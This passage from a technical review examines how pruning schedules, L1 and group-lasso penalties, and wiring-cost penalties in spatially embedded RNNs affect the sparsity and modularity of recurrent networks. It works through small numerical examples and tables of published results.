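s_t = s_f + (s_i − s_f)(1 − (t − t₀)/(nΔt))³,

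where s_i is the initial fraction of zeros, usually 0, and s_f the final one. For a target of 90 percent, the schedule removes 52 percent of the weights in the first quarter of the pruning period, has reached 79 percent by the middle and 89 percent after three quarters. Zhu and Gupta reason that a network has many redundant connections at the start and few near the end, so the last cuts should be small. They also advise pruning while the learning rate is still fairly high, since a network that can only take tiny steps has trouble recovering from a cut.

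Results on a speech recognizer support the gradual approach. *Exploring Sparsity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Narang, Elsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a network of 67 million weights trained for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Gradual pruning to 8.3 million weights gave a character error rate of 12.88 percent. Pruning to between 8 and 11 million weights all at once, between epochs 5 and 12, gave 13.3 to 13.8 percent. A single cut at epoch 15 left the network too little training time to recover, and the error rose to 26.3 percent. The algorithm removes all weights below a threshold that rises at rates chosen by hand, whereas Zhu and Gupta's schedule sets the fraction of weights to remove and derives the threshold from it. Pruned weights in the speech recognizer also continue to receive gradient updates, so a connection can return if an update raises its weight above the threshold.

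Researchers still use the cubic schedule. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) applies it to large language models, on the grounds that sudden pruning can destroy what the model has learned, while very slow pruning keeps disturbing training. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) combines it with recovery periods that grow from 8 training steps after the first cut to 248 after the last.

Magnitude pruning uses a weight's size as a stand-in for how much the loss would rise if the weight were removed. Methods from around 1990 estimated that rise from the second derivatives of the loss. Magnitude is much faster to compute, but it predicts the rise poorly when units differ in activity. A weight of 0.05 from a unit whose activity is around 10 has more effect than a weight of 0.4 from a unit whose activity is around 0.1.

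### One matrix under both methods

Take the four-unit network again, but with small weights where the zeros were and two medium ones from unit 3 to units 2 and 4:

| | from 1 | from 2 | from 3 | from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| to 2 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.15 | −0.80 |
| to 3 | 0.40 | −0.07 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| to 4 | 0.01 | 0.80 | −0.12 | 0.03 |

To see the effect of the L1 penalty alone, let the task loss be flat for 100 steps with ηλ = 0.001. Each weight then moves 0.1 towards zero:

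| | from 1 | from 2 | from 3 | from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.70 |
| to 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| to 4 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0 |

The penalty has removed eight weights, leaving a block-triangular matrix in which units 1 and 3 drive units 2 and 4. It has also weakened the connections that matter. Units 1 and 3 used to retain 0.9 of their common activity at each step, so a memory stored there halved in about seven steps. Now they retain 0.7, and it halves in about two. In real training, the loss would limit this shrinkage. A nonzero weight stops shrinking when a further reduction would raise the loss as fast as it lowers the penalty, that is, when |∂L/∂W_ij| = λ.

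We now prune the original matrix in two rounds, with a target of 10 zeros out of 16. The schedule sets the fraction of zeros after the first round at 0.625 × (1 − 1/8) = 0.547, which is 8.75 weights, or 8 after rounding down. This removes the same eight small weights, but the others keep their full values, including 0.15 and −0.12.

The result of the second round depends on the training between rounds. If the weights keep the same ranking by magnitude, the second round removes 0.15 and −0.12 and leaves two exact blocks. But suppose the task requires unit 2 to receive the value of unit 3, so that training raises the 0.15 to 0.45, while the weight from unit 3 to unit 1 falls from 0.40 to 0.38. The two smallest weights by magnitude are then −0.12 and 0.38, so the second round removes a connection within a block and keeps the 0.45 connection between the blocks.

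### The price in accuracy

Since an L1 penalty weakens the useful weights along with the useless ones, one would expect it to cost more accuracy than pruning. Narang, Undersander and Diamos (2017), in *Block-Sparse Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared the two in a speech recognizer with seven recurrent layers of 1,760 units:

| Training | Weights set to zero | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
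| No pruning or penalty | 0% | 15.4% |
| Magnitude pruning | 89.2% | 17.3% |
| L1 penalty | 83.6% | 24.8% |
| L1 penalty and pruning | 89.1% | 17.3% |

The L1 penalty alone removed fewer weights and did much more damage than it did in combination with pruning. It also needed a far higher λ to remove even that many, because pruning can work with a weak penalty.

The result doesn't hold for every network. Wen and colleagues took a trained language model with two LSTM layers of 1,500 units each and trained it further with an L1 penalty. More than 90 percent of the weights became zero, but the perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, rose only from 78.57 to 78.60. The two models differ in whether they overfit, meaning that they learn accidental details of the training data. The speech recognizer didn't overfit, so the penalty could only remove useful capacity. The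 language model overfits badly without some restraint, which an L1 penalty can provide. Narang and colleagues suspected that these penalties would suit overfitting models better. However, the comparison isn't clean, because the speech recognizer had the penalty from the start and the language model only after it had learned the task.

### Why neither method favours modules

The L1 cost is a sum of absolute values, so it stays the same if we move the weights to any other cells of the matrix. The pull on a single weight is λ times its sign, which doesn't depend on which two units the weight connects or on any other weight. Magnitude pruning depends only on how the weights rank by absolute value, so their positions don't affect it either.

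In their original cells, the six large weights of the four-unit network form two separate pairs of units, but the same weights can be rearranged to link all four. Weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and −0.8 can connect the units in a ring from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 back to 1, with the two weights of 0.4 running from unit 1 to unit 3 and from unit 2 to unit 4. Every unit then influences every other. The L1 cost is still 3.4 and ten of the sixteen entries are still zero, so neither method distinguishes the pairs from the ring.

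Any preference for blocks must come from the task loss. If two parts of a task are unrelated, weights between the units that serve them do not lower the loss, and a penalty will remove them. If one part uses a result from the other, at least one connecting weight lowers the loss and survives. The network may also use the same units for unrelated parts because sharing saves weights, in which case sparsity works against separation.

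Blocks are also unlikely to appear by chance. If we remove 99 percent of the weights of a 400-unit network at random, each unit is still connected to about 8 others, counting both directions, and the network will usually remain in one piece. In a random graph, the large connected piece breaks up at about one neighbour per unit, which here means 200 surviving weights out of 160,000. Yet at 8 neighbours per unit, the approximation of Guimerà and colleagues gives a modularity score Q of about 0.36. A pruned network can therefore have a fairly high modularity score while every unit can still reach nearly every other.

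### Blocks for hardware

Engineers also speak of block sparsity, and here the position of a weight does matter. Scattered zeros save less computing time than one might expect, because a processor must look up where each remaining weight belongs and fetch it from an irregular place in memory. Narang and colleagues therefore cut each matrix into square tiles of fixed size, for example 4 by 4 or 32 by 32 weights. Their block pruning takes the largest absolute weight in a tile and, if it falls below a rising threshold, sets the whole tile to zero. They also tried group lasso, which adds to the loss a term proportional to

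Σ_g √(sum of the squared weights in tile g).

Group lasso works like an L1 penalty on the L2 norms of the tiles, so it pushes all the weights in a tile towards zero together. Block pruning with tiles of 32 by 32 set 79.1 percent of the weights to zero at an error rate of 16.7 percent. Group lasso alone did badly, with an error rate of 30.1 percent, much as the L1 penalty alone had done.

The surviving tiles needn't lie on the diagonal. A layer of 1,760 units has 55 rows and 55 columns of such tiles. To split the layer into separate groups of 32 units, pruning would have to remove every tile off the diagonal, or 98.2 percent of the total. With 79.1 percent removed, each group still receives input from 11 or 12 groups on average, and nothing in the method makes it send output to those same groups. One could prune only off-diagonal tiles, but then the designer would have chosen the modules in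 advance.

Wen and colleagues remove whole hidden units. They group all the weights that lead into or out of a unit, through all the gates, and apply group lasso to these groups. In their language model, this cut the two layers from 1,500 units each to 373 and 315 and left the perplexity almost unchanged at 78.65. The network ran more than ten times as fast. A network built with those smaller layers from the start had a worse perplexity of 85.66. The pruned network is an ordinary LSTM with dense connections, so it is smaller but no more divided into blocks than before.

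Plain L1 penalties remove units too. In the L1 experiment on the same language model, 504 units in the first layer and 220 in the second lost all their weights, although the penalty treated each weight separately. A layer's overall sparsity therefore overstates how sparse the connections are among the units still in use. In the first layer, 8 percent of all weights survived, but most of the zeros involve dead units, those that lost all their weights. Among the 996 units still in use, about 15 percent of the possible recurrent and input weights remain. An investigator should delete the dead units before computing Q or drawing W.

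### A loophole for one-way connections

In networks with ReLU units, an L1 penalty on W alone can make W look more modular than the computation is. A short derivation shows that the penalty permits this, but how far trained networks go in this direction has to be tested empirically.

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so φ(dx) = dφ(x) for any positive d. Choose a positive scale d_i for each unit, let D be the diagonal matrix of these scales, and write g = D h for the rescaled state. Multiplying the update rule by D gives

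g(t+1) = φ(D W D⁻¹ g(t) + D W_in u(t) + D b),

and the readout becomes W_out D⁻¹ g(t) + b_o. If the starting state is rescaled as well, the outputs are identical for every input sequence. The weight from unit j to unit i has changed from W_ij to

W′_ij = (d_i / d_j) W_ij.

In a block-triangular network where group A drives group B and receives nothing back, we can give the units of A a scale of 1 and those of B a scale of 0.01. Weights within each group stay the same because they connect units of equal scale, while the weights from A to B shrink to a hundredth of their size. In the pruned four-unit matrix, the weights of 0.15 and −0.12 from unit 3 to units 2 and 4 become 0.0015 and −0.0012. The readout weights of units 2 and 4 grow a hundredfold to compensate, but this doesn't increase the penalty if it covers only W.

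Feedback limits how far rescaling can lower the sum. The scaling factors around any cycle multiply to 1, so rescaling can't change the product of the weights around it. For example, the factors for the cycle from unit 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 are d₂/d₁, d₃/d₂ and d₁/d₃. If two units are connected by weights of 0.9 in one direction and 0.1 in the other, rescaling can lower the sum from 1.0 to 0.6 by making both weights 0.3, but no further, because their product must remain 0.09. Rescaling doesn't change a unit's connection to itself.

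The penalty on one-way connections has no such lower bound. Wherever group A drives group B, shrinking B's scale lowers the penalty without affecting the loss, so gradient descent can always make these connections smaller. In a network without cycles, all of W can approach zero while the network still computes the same function, which means that an L1 penalty on W alone ultimately penalizes only feedback.

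Cutting the weights between the two blocks of such a W would damage the output exactly as much as before, because the enlarged readout weights magnify the small change in the hidden state. However, an investigator who plots W will see two clean blocks and may conclude that they hardly interact. The Q score and the tiny norm c of the weights between the blocks will seem to support that conclusion. Magnitude pruning would remove these weights among the first.

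One simple remedy is to penalize W_in and W_out along with W, which discourages large compensating weights. Another is to rescale every unit to the same typical activity before measuring Q or pruning, which removes the freedom to choose each unit's scale. Tanh units don't allow exact rescaling, because doubling the input of tanh doesn't double its output. They allow it approximately while their activity stays near zero, where tanh is almost linear.

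### Order instead of separation

A sparse recurrent network might develop a processing order, with signals passing from earlier units to later ones, without separating into groups. Song (2025) tested for this in *Pruning Increases Orderedness in Weight-Tied Recurrent Computation*, using a small recurrent layer with a constant input and connections between all units. The layer ran for three steps before giving its answer. It learned either XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, or the average of the sines of two numbers. It had 5 hidden units for XOR and 10 for the sines.

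Song defines orderedness as the largest share of absolute weight that can point forwards once the hidden units are in the best order. In matrix terms,

O = 1 − min (weight below the diagonal / total weight),

where the minimum covers all orderings of the hidden units. A network with no feedback between units has O = 1. The measure says nothing about separation. Our four-unit network with two exact blocks has a score of only 1 − 1.2/3.4 = 0.65, because one weight in each pair must point backwards. A chain in which unit 1 drives 2, 2 drives 3 and 3 drives 4 scores 1 and has no blocks to separate.

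Before training, the networks scored about 0.67. The table gives the increase averaged over 10 runs, with standard deviations. The untrained column is for networks that were pruned without being trained.

| Pruning | Untrained | XOR | Sines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.032 ± 0.047 | 0.023 ± 0.033 |
| Keep the largest half of the weights | 0.039 ± 0.032 | 0.116 ± 0.060 | 0.086 ± 0.037 |
| The same, introduced gradually | 0.038 ± 0.025 | 0.149 ± 0.073 | 0.086 ± 0.037 |
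| Remove each weight with probability ½ | 0.170 ± 0.062 | 0.243 ± 0.082 | 0.104 ± 0.047 |

Training without pruning hardly changed the order, and magnitude pruning increased it more in trained networks than in untrained ones. Song takes this as a sign that pruning and learning together produce a direction of flow. Random pruning increased the order even more, but Song regards this as an artefact of the definition, because with fewer weights it is easier to find an ordering that leaves little below the diagonal.

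The results for random pruning weaken the main claim, though. If we subtract the increase seen in untrained networks, magnitude pruning gains 0.077 on XOR and random pruning 0.073, so selecting weights by size made almost no difference on that task. Magnitude pruning does gain more than random pruning on the sines, but the untrained networks were the size used for XOR, so the sines task lacks a proper control. Song also found too much variation between runs to draw firm conclusions about how orderedness depends on sparsity.

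Song mentions that no block structure emerged, but this refers to the rectangular blocks above the diagonal that would make the layer equivalent to a conventional network of successive layers. Their absence isn't evidence about separate subsystems. The experiment weakly supports the idea that pruning produces order, but it leaves open whether pruning produces separate subsystems, since a network with 5 or 10 hidden units and a single function to compute had little to separate.

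### Several tasks at once

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks with a weight penalty to apply five rules to the same pair of binary numbers a and b: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The networks were feedforward, meaning that signals pass once from input to output. They had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units, and each rule had its own seven output units. The penalty covered every weight matrix, including the readout, so it avoided the loophole of a penalty on W alone.

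To find out what a weight does, they set it to zero and measured how much the output for each rule changed. For each rule and each matrix, they then selected the top quarter of the weights by this score. Their measure of specialization, M, asks how far the importance of a selected weight is concentrated on one rule. If p_r is the share that belongs to rule r, a weight scores

(Σ_r p_r² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5),

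and M is the average of these scores, weighted by importance. A weight that serves only one rule scores 1, one that serves all five equally scores 0, and one that serves two equally scores 0.375. M has nothing to do with the modularity score Q, which depends on connections between groups of units. A cheaper estimate of the same importance, based on gradients, allowed them to follow M during training.

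The strength of the L1 penalty ranged from 0 to 10, with 30 networks at each setting. A strength of 5 on this scale corresponds to a coefficient of 1 in the loss. In the deepest block of hidden-layer weights, the median M at the end of training was 0.277 without a penalty, 0.481 at strength 1, 0.883 at strength 5 and 0.874 at strength 10. M rose less in the middle block, and the first block remained largely shared between rules. At strength 5, specialization in the deepest block increased during training, with the median M rising from 0.516 after 1,000 epochs to 0.883 after 5,000.

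Shi and colleagues also compared penalties on |w| raised to the powers 0.5, 1 and 2, all at strength 5. Exponents 0.5 and 1 gave small, specialized sets of weights, while exponent 2 gave larger, less specialized ones. This fits how the penalties behave near zero. As a weight shrinks, the pull toward zero vanishes with exponent 2, stays constant with exponent 1 and grows with exponent 0.5. A weight that contributes slightly to several rules can therefore survive under the squared penalty but tends to disappear under the others.

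When Shi and colleagues kept only the weights selected for one rule and set the others to zero, the network retained much of its accuracy on that rule and lost accuracy on the rest. They could also compute a(a + b) without further training by feeding the output of the addition part into the multiplication part. At penalty strengths 5 and 10, this was at least as accurate as the full network. Combining parts also worked without a penalty, but the sets of weights were much larger. They counted accuracy bit by bit, and even a damaged network gets many bits right, so the size of the losses is hard to judge.

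They repeated the selection test on a small transformer, which relates the elements of a sequence through attention instead of recurrence. In 23 runs, the selected weights again did best on their own rule. They didn't report how M varied with the penalty in the transformer.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to recurrent networks. The strongest specialization appeared next to outputs that the designers had already divided into five sets by rule. If a unit there drops its connections to four of the sets, all its incoming weights count as specialized. A feedforward network can also share its early layers across rules and divide its late ones, because each layer has its own weights. An RNN uses the same W at every step, so a weight that helps read the input at the start of a trial is still active when the network prepares its answer.

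Evidence from recurrent networks is less encouraging. An L1 penalty mattered much less than the activation function for the clusters that Yang and colleagues found. Even in Shi and colleagues' networks, M only shows that single weights serve single rules. It doesn't show that the units behind one rule are connected mainly to each other, which an investigator would need to study them as a block.

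## Penalising long connections in spatially embedded networks

L1 penalties and magnitude pruning ignore which two units a weight connects. If the designer gives every unit a fixed position, the penalty can also depend on a connection's length, so that longer connections are penalised more. Jacobs and Jordan (1992), in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, used this idea to study how modules develop in the brain. They started from evidence that casts doubt on how modular the brain is at birth, which might mean that some of its modularity arises during development. Their earlier work had studied learning systems that discover modules already present in the environment. A bias towards short connections could also produce modules from the layout of the network itself.

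Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to modern RNNs in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings*. They call the resulting network a spatially embedded RNN, or seRNN. They wanted to explain features of brains, not to make networks easier to interpret. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023) describes the system as a model of a very simplified brain under physical constraints.

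### From weight to wiring cost

Training a seRNN minimizes

L + γ Σ_ij |W_ij| D_ij C_ij,

where L is the task loss, γ sets the strength of the penalty, D_ij is the distance between units i and j, and C_ij is their communicability, a measure of how easily signals pass between them. If every D_ij and C_ij were 1, this would be the ordinary L1 penalty. With the distances but without C, it is the wiring cost, which multiplies each absolute weight by its length.

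The L1 penalty had the same threshold λ for every weight, whereas under the wiring cost a connection stays absent unless it would reduce the task loss by more than γD_ij per unit of weight. Achterberg and colleagues placed 100 units on a grid of 5 by 5 by 4. If neighbours are a distance of 1 apart, opposite corners are √(4² + 4² + 3²) = 6.4 apart, so the penalty per unit of weight is 6.4 times as large for the longest connection as for the shortest. Of the 9,900 possible connections between different units, only 470 have length 1, and the average length is 3.06.

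Suppose the task loss is flat and ηγ, the learning rate times the penalty strength, is 0.001. A weight of 0.3 between neighbours then takes 300 steps to reach zero, while the same weight between opposite corners takes 47.

The penalty can now distinguish between two arrangements of the six large weights in the four-unit network. The weights could form two separate pairs or link all four units in a ring, and the L1 penalty was 3.4 either way. If the units lie on a line, with unit 1 at position 0, unit 3 at 1, unit 2 at 5 and unit 4 at 6, the separate pairs have a wiring cost of 2.4 and the ring has a wiring cost of 14.1.

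But the low penalty for the separate pairs depends on these positions. If units 2 and 3 trade places, the penalty rises from 2.4 to 12, even though the network computes the same thing. Training can't move the units of a seRNN, so each group has to form from units that are already close together.

A low wiring cost doesn't require blocks either, since the evenly wired 20 by 20 grid had only short connections and no natural boundaries. Signals can also cross the network in small steps. One connection of weight 1 and length 4 has a wiring cost of 4, and so does a relay of four connections, each of weight 1 and length 1. The relay takes longer, but several signals can share it, and its wiring cost is then lower than that of separate long connections. Penalising wiring cost can therefore lead distant groups to share the units that lie between them.

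### What communicability adds

The last factor in the loss depends on all the routes between two units. It is a matrix exponential,

C = exp(S^(−1/2) |W| S^(−1/2)),

where S is a diagonal matrix that holds each unit's strength, meaning its total connection weight. Let A stand for the matrix inside the exponential. Its entries are |W_ij| / √(s_i s_j), the absolute weights divided by the strengths of the two units. Written out as a series,

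C = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Here A contains the direct connections, A² adds up the two-step routes, A³ the three-step routes, and so on. Longer routes count for less because their divisors are larger. Sheeran and colleagues explain that dividing by strength dampens the influence of unusually large weights. It also means that doubling all the weights leaves C unchanged.

The penalty is larger for connections between units that communicate well, which is meant to encourage efficient communication by discouraging redundant connections. If two units can already reach each other by other short routes, a direct connection adds little, so training should remove it before a connection that joins otherwise remote parts of the network.

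For example, suppose a network has two groups of three units, with weights of 1 in both directions between all members of a group, and one unit in the first group is connected to one unit in the second with the same weight. The factor C_ij is 0.64 between the two units in each group that have no outside connection, 0.57 between either of them and the third member, and 0.38 between the two units that join the groups. About a third of the difference between 0.64 and 0.38 comes from indirect routes, since two members of a group are also connected through the third. The rest comes from the division by strength, because the two units that join the groups have more connections.

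At equal length, the communicability factor favours bridges between groups over connections within a tight group. Combined with the penalty on distance, it favours many short connections and a few shortcuts. In such a network, called a small world, neighbours are closely interconnected and any two units are only a few steps apart. That may be a good design for a brain, but an investigator who wants separate blocks would want to remove the bridges that communicability protects.

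Under this formula, adding a connection between separate blocks can even lower the penalty. In one example, two isolated pairs of units have weights of 1 in both directions and a distance of 1 within each pair. A new connection then links one unit from each pair, with weights of 0.1 in both directions. With γ = 1, the penalties are as follows.

| Penalty | Separate pairs | With a link of length 1 | With a link of length 6.4 |
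|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| Weight × distance | 4.00 | 4.20 | 5.28 |
| Weight × distance × communicability | 4.70 | 4.45 | 4.58 |

The full penalty falls when a weak link connects the pairs, even over the longest distance on the grid. The new weight raises the strength of the units at its ends, which lowers the normalized weights of their existing connections and therefore the penalty on them. The link's communicability is proportional to its weight w, so its own penalty is proportional to w², whereas the reduction on the other connections is proportional to w. For a small enough w the reduction is larger, provided that the units have other penalised connections. Exact blocks of this kind therefore aren't a minimum of the full penalty, and training will keep weak links between them unless those links increase the task loss.

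Self-connections show the same effect. A unit is at zero distance from itself, so its self-connection incurs no penalty, however large the weight. The self-connection also adds to the unit's strength, which lowers the penalty on its other connections. For two units connected only to each other by equal weights, C_ij is 1.18. If each also has a self-connection of the same size, C_ij falls to 0.86. A seRNN can therefore reduce its total penalty by using self-connections to store information in single units.

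This matters for the modularity score Q, because including the diagonal of W can change the score greatly. For example, a network of 100 units with equal self-connections and no other recurrent weights consists of 100 separate modules and has a Q of 0.99. The penalty also covers only W, so it does not close the loophole for one-way connections in networks with ReLU units.

### A thousand networks of each kind

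Achterberg and colleagues trained 1,000 seRNNs and 1,000 networks with an L1 penalty, all with 100 hidden units, on a task that requires a short memory and one comparison. The network sees a goal in one corner of a 3 by 3 grid for 20 steps, and the goal then disappears for 10 steps. For the last 20 steps, the network sees two options and must choose the one closer to the goal. Sheeran and colleagues, who used the same task, put chance at 25 percent. A network that forgot the goal but still picked one of the two options would be right about half the time. Achterberg and colleagues analyzed only networks with an accuracy above 90 percent, which such guessing can't reach.

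The seRNNs were more modular on average (Cohen's d = 1.07) and had higher small-worldness (d = 0.59). Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Small-worldness compares how clustered the connections are with how many steps separate two units, each relative to a random network.

An effect size of 1.07 is large by convention, but if both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, the distributions still overlap by 59 percent. A randomly chosen seRNN would then be more modular than a randomly chosen L1 network 78 percent of the time. For small-worldness, the overlap is 77 percent, and the seRNN would score higher 66 percent of the time. Someone who trains a single seRNN may well end up with a less modular network than an L1 penalty would have given.

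The strength of the penalty, γ, also matters a great deal. Achterberg and colleagues varied γ across their networks, and the brain-like features appeared together with good performance only in a narrow range. A very weak penalty leaves the wiring almost unconstrained, and a very strong one stops the network from learning the task. A value of γ that works for one penalty is also a poor guide to the right value for another. The average connection on the grid is 3.06 units long, so at the same γ the wiring cost penalises an average connection about three times as heavily as L1 does, and communicability then changes the penalty further. Sparsity alone raises Q, so a fair comparison has to use networks that end up equally sparse. The size of the network may matter too, and *Paying the price for reach* (2025) examines how it affects efficient wiring.

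### Goal and choice

Achterberg and colleagues also looked at what the units in seRNNs respond to. Information about the goal was concentrated in one part of the space, forming something like a spatial module, while information about the choices was spread out.

The units themselves remained mixed. Achterberg and colleagues correlated the units' selectivity for the goal with their selectivity for the choices. The correlation would be strongly negative if some units responded only to the goal and the others only to the choices. Its median was −0.303 in the L1 networks and −0.057 in the seRNNs. Squaring these values shows that the two kinds of selectivity share 9 percent of their variation in the L1 networks and 0.3 percent in the seRNNs. In a typical seRNN, a unit's selectivity for the goal is therefore almost no help in predicting its selectivity for the choices.

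The distance penalty thus made the wiring more modular but the units less specialized than an L1 penalty did. This makes it hard to interpret a structural module as a task component, such as storing the goal or comparing it with the options. Suppose a block of W covers the part of the grid where the goal information is concentrated. Many of its units will also respond to the choices, and deleting the block may disrupt both the memory and the comparison. Calling the block a "goal module" would therefore describe its function poorly, even though the goal information is concentrated there.

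The task's structure may explain part of the pattern. During the delay, the input no longer contains the goal's location, so the recurrent connections, which the penalty makes mostly short, have to preserve it. The choices remain in the input until the end, and in these networks the input reaches every unit directly, so information about the choices can be available everywhere without long recurrent connections. If so, the spatial pattern reflects how long the network has to store each piece of information more than a division of labour.

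A correlation near zero doesn't show that every unit is mixed, because some units would still respond to only goal or only choice if selectivity for the two varied independently. The correlation also describes single units, whereas a functional module may be a subspace of their joint activity. A double dissociation would be stronger evidence, but it is difficult to obtain with this task because both components contribute to the same answer, so failing at either one lowers the same accuracy.

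### Separate penalties and spiking networks

To test whether the structural result depends on this task or on this kind of unit, Sheeran and colleagues also trained networks of spiking neurons. Each spiking unit accumulates its input, loses some of it over time, and sends a brief pulse when the total crosses a threshold. Each unit could learn its own rate of loss. The networks had to classify recordings of the spoken digits zero to nine in English and German (20 classes). A model of the inner ear had converted the recordings into pulses.

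The spiking seRNNs again became more modular than spiking networks with an L1 penalty. The spiking networks weren't especially good at the task, and Sheeran and colleagues kept those with an accuracy above 45 percent, where chance is 5 percent. They used 100 spiking networks per type of penalty, compared with 1,000 ordinary networks.

The second question was what kind of modularity the penalty produces. Sheeran and colleagues answered it with the Shannon entropy of the weights. They divide each weight by the total to get shares p_ij and then, up to a constant factor, compute

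H = −Σ_ij p_ij log₂ p_ij.

H is low if a few connections hold most of the weight. If 9,900 connections share the weight equally, H is 13.3, and if 470 do, it is 8.9. In both the ordinary and the spiking networks, seRNNs ended with a lower entropy than L1 networks. Among seRNNs, the more modular networks had lower entropy, but modular L1 networks had high entropy.

Sheeran and colleagues conclude that many modular arrangements are possible but that spatial constraints confine the network to a small and predictable set of them. The entropy supports only part of this conclusion. It measures how concentrated the weight is but not where it lies, since moving the same weights to other cells of W doesn't change it. It also falls when a network becomes sparser. The evidence about location comes from connection lengths. In an example seRNN, the correlation between weight and length was −0.427 halfway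 through training and −0.284 at the end, while an L1 network showed no such relation. By the end, a linear relation with length accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in weight.

To separate the parts of the loss, Sheeran and colleagues trained two more types of network, one penalising weight times distance and the other penalising weight times communicability. The networks with only the distance penalty had the lowest entropy of all four types. Adding communicability therefore spread the weight out more, which agrees with the calculation for the two pairs, where the full penalty rewarded extra weak links. Distance alone looks like the better choice for getting a W with few connections, although low entropy does not guarantee high modularity.

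The penalty also changed the dynamics. Sheeran and colleagues examined the eigenvalues of W, which describe how patterns of activity would grow, fade or oscillate if the network were linear. The largest eigenvalue was smaller in seRNNs than in L1 networks. Complex eigenvalues, which produce oscillations of any period, became rarer as the penalty grew stronger, until nearly all eigenvalues were real. A symmetric matrix always has real eigenvalues, and Sheeran and colleagues suggest that W becomes symmetric because the distance between two units is the same in both directions.

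The wiring penalty can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't depend on the signs of the weights. In the four-unit network, units 2 and 4 oscillate because their mutual weights are 0.8 and −0.8. If both weights were 0.8, the wiring cost would be the same, but the eigenvalues would be real. Equal costs in both directions make two connections more likely to survive together but don't make their weights equal, so the rest of the explanation must lie in the task or in how the network learns.

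If W does become nearly symmetric, purely one-way connections between groups become rare. This helps an investigator, because such connections make Q hard to interpret and create the loophole in ReLU networks. But influence then runs both ways, so the investigator can no longer start by analyzing a group that drives the others.

### Networks with the shape of a brain

Later studies replace the regular grid with real brain anatomy. *Cortically Embedded RNNs* (Sevenster, 2025) places units at the centres of macaque and human cortical areas and penalises connections by their distance along the cortical surface. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* (Beyh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 regions of the human left hemisphere and tracks the wiring during training.

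The task of Beyh and colleagues is harder than choosing between two options. The network sees a sample stimulus and then three test stimuli, one at a time with delays between them. It must respond only to the test that matches the sample. They trained 100 networks of each of three types:

| Type | Where inputs enter and outputs leave | Pull towards brain geometry | Final accuracy | Training epochs until accuracy levelled off |
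|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | All 100 units | No | 92.0% | 4,019 |
| Masked | 14 visual units in, 27 others out | No | 74.3% | 21,150 |
| Brain-shaped | 14 visual units in, 27 others out | Yes | 75.9% | 11,729 |

Restricting the inputs and outputs caused most of the loss in accuracy. With that restriction in place, the pull towards brain geometry nearly halved the training time without lowering accuracy. The comparison doesn't show how geometry would affect a network whose inputs reach every unit.

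For the brain-shaped networks, Beyh and colleagues add to the loss a term that falls as the signed weights become more correlated with the proximities between regions. They define the proximity of two regions as 1 minus the ratio of their distance to the average distance. All three types of network also have an ordinary squared-weight penalty. A weight matrix equal to the proximities would minimize the correlation term, and it would give two regions at twice the average distance a weight of −1. The term therefore favours excitation between neighbours but allows strong inhibition over long distances, so the networks don't minimize a wiring cost.

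The wiring went through three stages. In the first, W quickly came to resemble the map of proximities, while accuracy stayed at zero. In the second, the resemblance remained high, and the network's activity began to predict brain scans of people doing a different memory task. Accuracy rose mainly in the third stage, as the resemblance fell, reaching an intermediate level by the end. Networks with the same resemblance could behave very differently. At a resemblance of about 0.25, networks predicted the brain scans no better than chance early in training but predicted them well late in training.

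The networks thus developed spatial structure first, then lost part of it in learning the task. This is probably because a network can satisfy the geometric term directly by adjusting its weights, while the task takes thousands of epochs to learn. The example seRNN of Sheeran and colleagues may have developed similarly, since its correlation between weight and length also weakened in the second half of training. Modules that appear early in the training of such networks may therefore reflect the positions of the units more than anything the network has learned.

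During the third stage, Beyh and colleagues measured the connections among the 59 units that neither received inputs nor produced outputs. They took absolute weights, removed self-connections and kept the strongest 20 percent. Clustering increased, meaning that units connected to the same neighbour became more likely to be connected to each other. The participation coefficient, which is high when a unit spreads its connections evenly over several modules, also increased. The networks developed well-connected hubs, and their strong connections became longer on average.

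A rising participation coefficient is undesirable if the goal is separate blocks. In a network with exact blocks, every unit's participation coefficient would be zero, because all its connections would stay inside its own module. As these networks learned, they formed tighter neighbourhoods but also connected those neighbourhoods more closely.

Beyh and colleagues interpret the long connections that appear despite the geometric constraint as a sign that the task needs them. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it would be under a wiring cost because, as they acknowledge, their geometric term does not penalise long connections as such. Strong inhibition between distant regions can even help to satisfy it, and this inhibition counts as a strong long connection once the signs of the weights are removed. As task performance improved, strong connections did not lengthen in the same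 way in the masked networks, which had no geometric term.

### How much is geometry alone

None of this shows that a distance penalty creates modules beyond those that any locally wired network would have. To estimate the purely geometric effect on the 5 by 5 by 4 grid without training, one can connect each unit to its neighbours with equal weights, cut the grid into boxes and compute Q. The last column gives the Q that the approximation of Guimerà and colleagues predicts for the best division of a random network with the same number of connections.

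| Local wiring | Average connections per unit | Division | Q | Q for random wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours only | 4.7 | 8 boxes | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Diagonal neighbours as well | 15.9 | 4 boxes | 0.42 | 0.20 |

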